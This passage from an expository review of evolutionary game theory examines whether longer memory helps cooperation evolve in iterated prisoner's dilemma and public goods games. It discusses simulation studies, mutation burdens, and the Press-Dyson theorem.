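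These are upper limits, because most entries go unused most of the time. Two memory-five players who cooperate without mistakes use only the entry for five rounds of mutual cooperation, so changes to the other 1,023 have no immediate effect. Those changes still gradually destroy the punishments, much as drift replaces TFT with ALLC. When players make mistakes, they use more of the entries, so more of the harm from miscopying is immediate and selection can remove damaged copies.

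The size of the burden also depends on how the strategy is represented. TFT would need 1,024 entries as a memory-five list, but as a machine it needs only two states and four transitions. Lindgren's lists grew with every remembered move, whereas the automata in the 2006 model could track a long punishment with a few states.

In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) applied mutation to each gene separately, so longer strategies mutate more often. Their memory-one players had five genes, one for the opening move and four for the responses, and each gene was a probability of cooperating. A mutation replaced one gene with a random number. The 1,024 players sat on a grid and each played its eight neighbours, with Axelrod's payoffs and no payoff deducted for memory. Cooperation evolved when the mutation rate was 0.5 per cent per gene,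 and defection evolved when it was 5 per cent. The change came near 2.5 per cent, when about one offspring in eight carried a mutation. Cooperation survived over a narrower range of mutation rates when offspring could appear anywhere on the grid instead of next to their parents.

Memory-two players had 21 genes. Their cooperation withstood more mutations per strategy than that of memory-one players, although one might expect from the illustration above that it would collapse sooner. The cooperation of memory-three players withstood more still. Iliopoulos and colleagues' explanation is that mutation makes partners harder to predict, and players who remember more can predict them better.

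This comparison favours long memories because it counts mutations per strategy. At the same rate per gene, a memory-two strategy has 4.2 times as many mutations as a memory-one strategy, so it tolerates a higher rate per gene only if its limit per strategy is more than 4.2 times as high. The simulations show that cooperation among players with longer memories can tolerate a good deal of miscopying, but they do not show that such players would displace players with shorter memories, because every player in a run had the same memory length.

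### What longer memory makes possible

Despite these burdens, longer memory often leads to more cooperation when it carries no cost. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* examines the smallest increase in memory, from remembering the partner's last move to remembering one's own as well. The model has 100 players, rare mutation and mistakes in 1 per cent of moves. With only the four deterministic reactive strategies, the population spent 62 per cent of its time at always defect (ALLD). With all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and a low cost of cooperating, WSLS was the most common, at 26 per cent against 11 per cent for ALLD. Under strong selection, WSLS reached nearly 100 per cent.

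This advantage disappears when cooperating costs more than half of its benefit, the same limit as in Imhof and colleagues' model with four strategies. Allowing more strategies can also reduce cooperation. When the cost of cooperation was low, memory-one players that could choose any probabilities cooperated less than players limited to the 16 deterministic strategies. Mutants slightly different from WSLS did only slightly worse, so they often spread, and defectors could invade some of them more easily.

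Each population in that model had a fixed memory, but Stewart and Plotkin (2016) let memory evolve in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*. Their players took part in an endless public goods game, in which each contribution costs C and produces a benefit B that the whole group shares equally. A strategy with memory m responded to how often the player and the others had cooperated in the last m rounds. Strategies mutated to random ones of the same memory length, and memory grew or shrank by one round at a tenth of that rate. The population had ten members, with C = 1 and B = 1.2.

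In two-player games, memory lengthened steadily, cooperators replaced defectors, and the average payoff rose five- to tenfold. When all ten players played together, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection remained the more common outcome.

Group size matters because a contributor gets back a smaller share of the benefit in a larger group. With two players, contributing costs 1 and returns 0.6 to each player. The contributor's net loss is 0.4 and the partner gains 0.6, so this is a donation game in which the benefit is 1.5 times the cost. With ten players, contributing returns only 0.12 to the contributor, a net loss of 0.88. Punishment is also less effective in a large group, since a player can't withhold a contribution from the defector alone.

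In the two-player case, some memory-one strategies resist every invader, however long its memory. But the population keeps drifting from these strategies to weaker ones, as in the cycles described earlier. Stewart and Plotkin found that longer memories evolved because strategies that had them punished more effectively, which made them better on average at invading the weaker ones. Longer memory also raised the ratio of cooperative to defecting strategies among those that resist invasion, so the population spent more time cooperating.

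This held even when memory was costly. With a substantial cost, memory in two-player games settled at an intermediate length, and cooperation still increased. This is the most direct evidence that an explicit cost need not stop memory from evolving. However, the population had only ten players, and in a population that small a slightly costly strategy can easily become fixed by chance, although the model's strong selection works against this. The same cost could stop memory from evolving in a population of 1,000.

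In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026), strategies with a two-round memory made up 61 per cent of the final population, those with a one-round memory about 26 per cent and those with none about 14 per cent. The simulation had 100 players, games of 20 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, mistakes in 2 per cent of moves and a mutation rate of 5 per cent. A mutant could adopt any available strategy, and payoffs were not reduced for longer memory.

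There were only ten strategies, however. Three had no memory, four remembered one round, and three were among the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds. The most common of these last three, at 28 per cent, was a tolerant version of TFT that defects only after two defections in a row. With 2 per cent mistakes, two of these tolerant players earn about 2.98 per round, while two TFT players earn about 2.80 because they retaliate after every mistake. The tolerant version needs only one more state than TFT, so a complexity cost of 0.01 would barely reduce that lead.

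But the ten strategies did not include the one that best exploits this tolerance, which is to defect every other round. A player who does this never triggers punishment and averages 4 per round against the tolerant strategy. Ordinary TFT also has a small advantage when almost everyone is tolerant. It answers a partner's slip with one defection, which the partner forgives, and so earns about 0.04 more per round. TFT and the tolerant strategy therefore each do best when rare, so one would expect a mixture of the two rather than a complete takeover by the one with the longer memory.

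Li and colleagues also report that each of the three two-round strategies took over a population of defectors in all 50 trials, starting from ten players out of 100. This does not show that the second round of memory helped, because TFT, which remembers one round, needs only about 2.7 per cent of the population to gain on ALLD in a 20-round game without mistakes. The tolerant version needs about 5.9 per cent. Longer memory did not produce more cooperation either. Populations limited to the four one-round strategies and those limited to the three two-round strategies both cooperated in 80 per cent of moves.

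Using every deterministic strategy of a given memory avoids the problem of a hand-picked list. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, did so for populations arranged in networks, assuming weak selection, rare mutation and free memory. They calculated how large b/c must be before players cooperate more than half the time. If the network requires a ratio of τ when the game lasts one round, then in an endless game without mistakes the requirement is

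(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5) for reactive strategies, and

(529τ + 239)/(239τ + 529) for memory-one strategies.

When τ was 10, for example, repetition lowered the required ratio to 3.4 with reactive strategies and 1.9 with memory-one strategies. Each additional round of memory lowered it further.

The advantage of longer memory depends on long games. When δ is low, Sun and colleagues found that shorter memories supported more cooperation, because most games ended before players had enough history to use a longer one. Memory-one strategies supported more cooperation than reactive ones when mistakes were rare, but less when mistakes were frequent. Players with different memories never competed in this model, so it shows how each amount of memory affects a population, but not whether that amount would evolve.

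Population size and mutation can matter more than memory. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which memory had no cost. In populations of 1,000 or more, with 1 per cent of players mutating in each generation, one round of memory was enough to bring payoffs close to the maximum in every game studied. This held in large populations even when the cost of cooperating was 99.7 per cent of its benefit. When strategies remembered two rounds and the cost was about 95 per cent of the benefit, the median payoff was 54 per cent of the maximum among 100 players, 97 per cent among 1,000 and 99 per cent among 10,000.

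Two rounds of memory were necessary only in some versions of the snowdrift game, in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the partner and the pair earns most by taking turns. Memory-one strategies can take turns, but populations that started from random strategies usually got stuck in a pattern where each player kept the same role for long stretches. With memory-two strategies there are many more stable ways to take turns, and populations always evolved one of them.

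Nowak's results depend on generating mutants in a way that makes good strategies easier to find. Two thirds of the new probabilities were almost 0 or almost 1. When mutants drew all their probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, few games reached the highest payoff. This fits Schmid and colleagues' explanation of why memory is a handicap, since good strategies tend to have probabilities near 0 or 1, and strategies with longer memory have more probabilities to get right.

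But evolution doesn't have to find one particular strategy. Even with Nowak's bias, a given pattern of extremes across all 16 entries of a memory-two strategy would arise about once in 43 million mutants, and a run with 1,000 players produced about 10 million. Populations still reached nearly the highest payoff, so a great many memory-two strategies must be good enough. Having more strategies to search is less of a handicap if more of them are good.

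These results all assume that memory is free, so they don't show what would happen in a large population with a complexity cost. Large populations help cooperation in Nowak's simulations partly because frequent mutation keeps them diverse, which slows the drift towards ALLC. With a cost on states, selection would also favour ALLC, and more effectively in larger populations.

### Is a longer memory any use against a shorter one?

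In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that in an endless game against a fixed memory-one opponent, a player with a longer memory can do no better than one who remembers only one round, which seems to make longer memory pointless.

The proof uses the fact that a memory-one opponent responds only to the last round, so the payoffs depend on how often the other player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes. For any long-memory strategy, one can build a memory-one strategy that cooperates after each outcome as often as the long-memory strategy does against this opponent. The four outcomes then occur as often as before, and both players earn the same. If longer memory lowers a player's payoff, the memory-one strategy earns more, as Stewart and Plotkin point out.

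A memory-one replacement works only against the opponent it was built for. For example, the strategy that did well in Lindgren's simulation punishes a defection with two rounds of mutual defection. Against ALLD, it returns to cooperating after half of the rounds in which both players defected. A memory-one strategy can copy this by cooperating with probability one half after mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, ALLD earns 2.33 per round against either strategy.

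The two strategies differ when each plays against itself. After a mistake, two players with the longer memory both defect for two rounds and then both cooperate again. They lose an average of 4.5 points each, including the round of the mistake. Two players with the memory-one copy each cooperate with probability one half after every round of mutual defection, so they resume cooperation only when both happen to cooperate in the same round. They lose an average of 9.5 points each per mistake.

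If each player makes a wrong move with a small probability e, a pair makes about 2e mistakes per round, and the longer memory is worth about 10e per round to a population that has it. That would cover a cost of 0.01 for a third state once e reached 0.001. Press and Dyson's theorem does not rule out this gain, because it applies to matches against a memory-one opponent, and here both players have the longer memory.

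The theorem limits what an invader can gain from memory. A memory-one strategy that resists every memory-one mutant also resists mutants with any length of memory. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar protection for players who react to the partner's last n moves. Some of these strategies can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium even if the partner remembers more.

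Longer memory can also make new kinds of strategy possible. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, study "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with their own kind and never let a partner earn more than they do. TFT meets the second condition but not the first, since a mistake leads two TFT players to retaliate against each other. No memory-one strategy meets both. They found that dividing the population into groups helps friendly rivals evolve.
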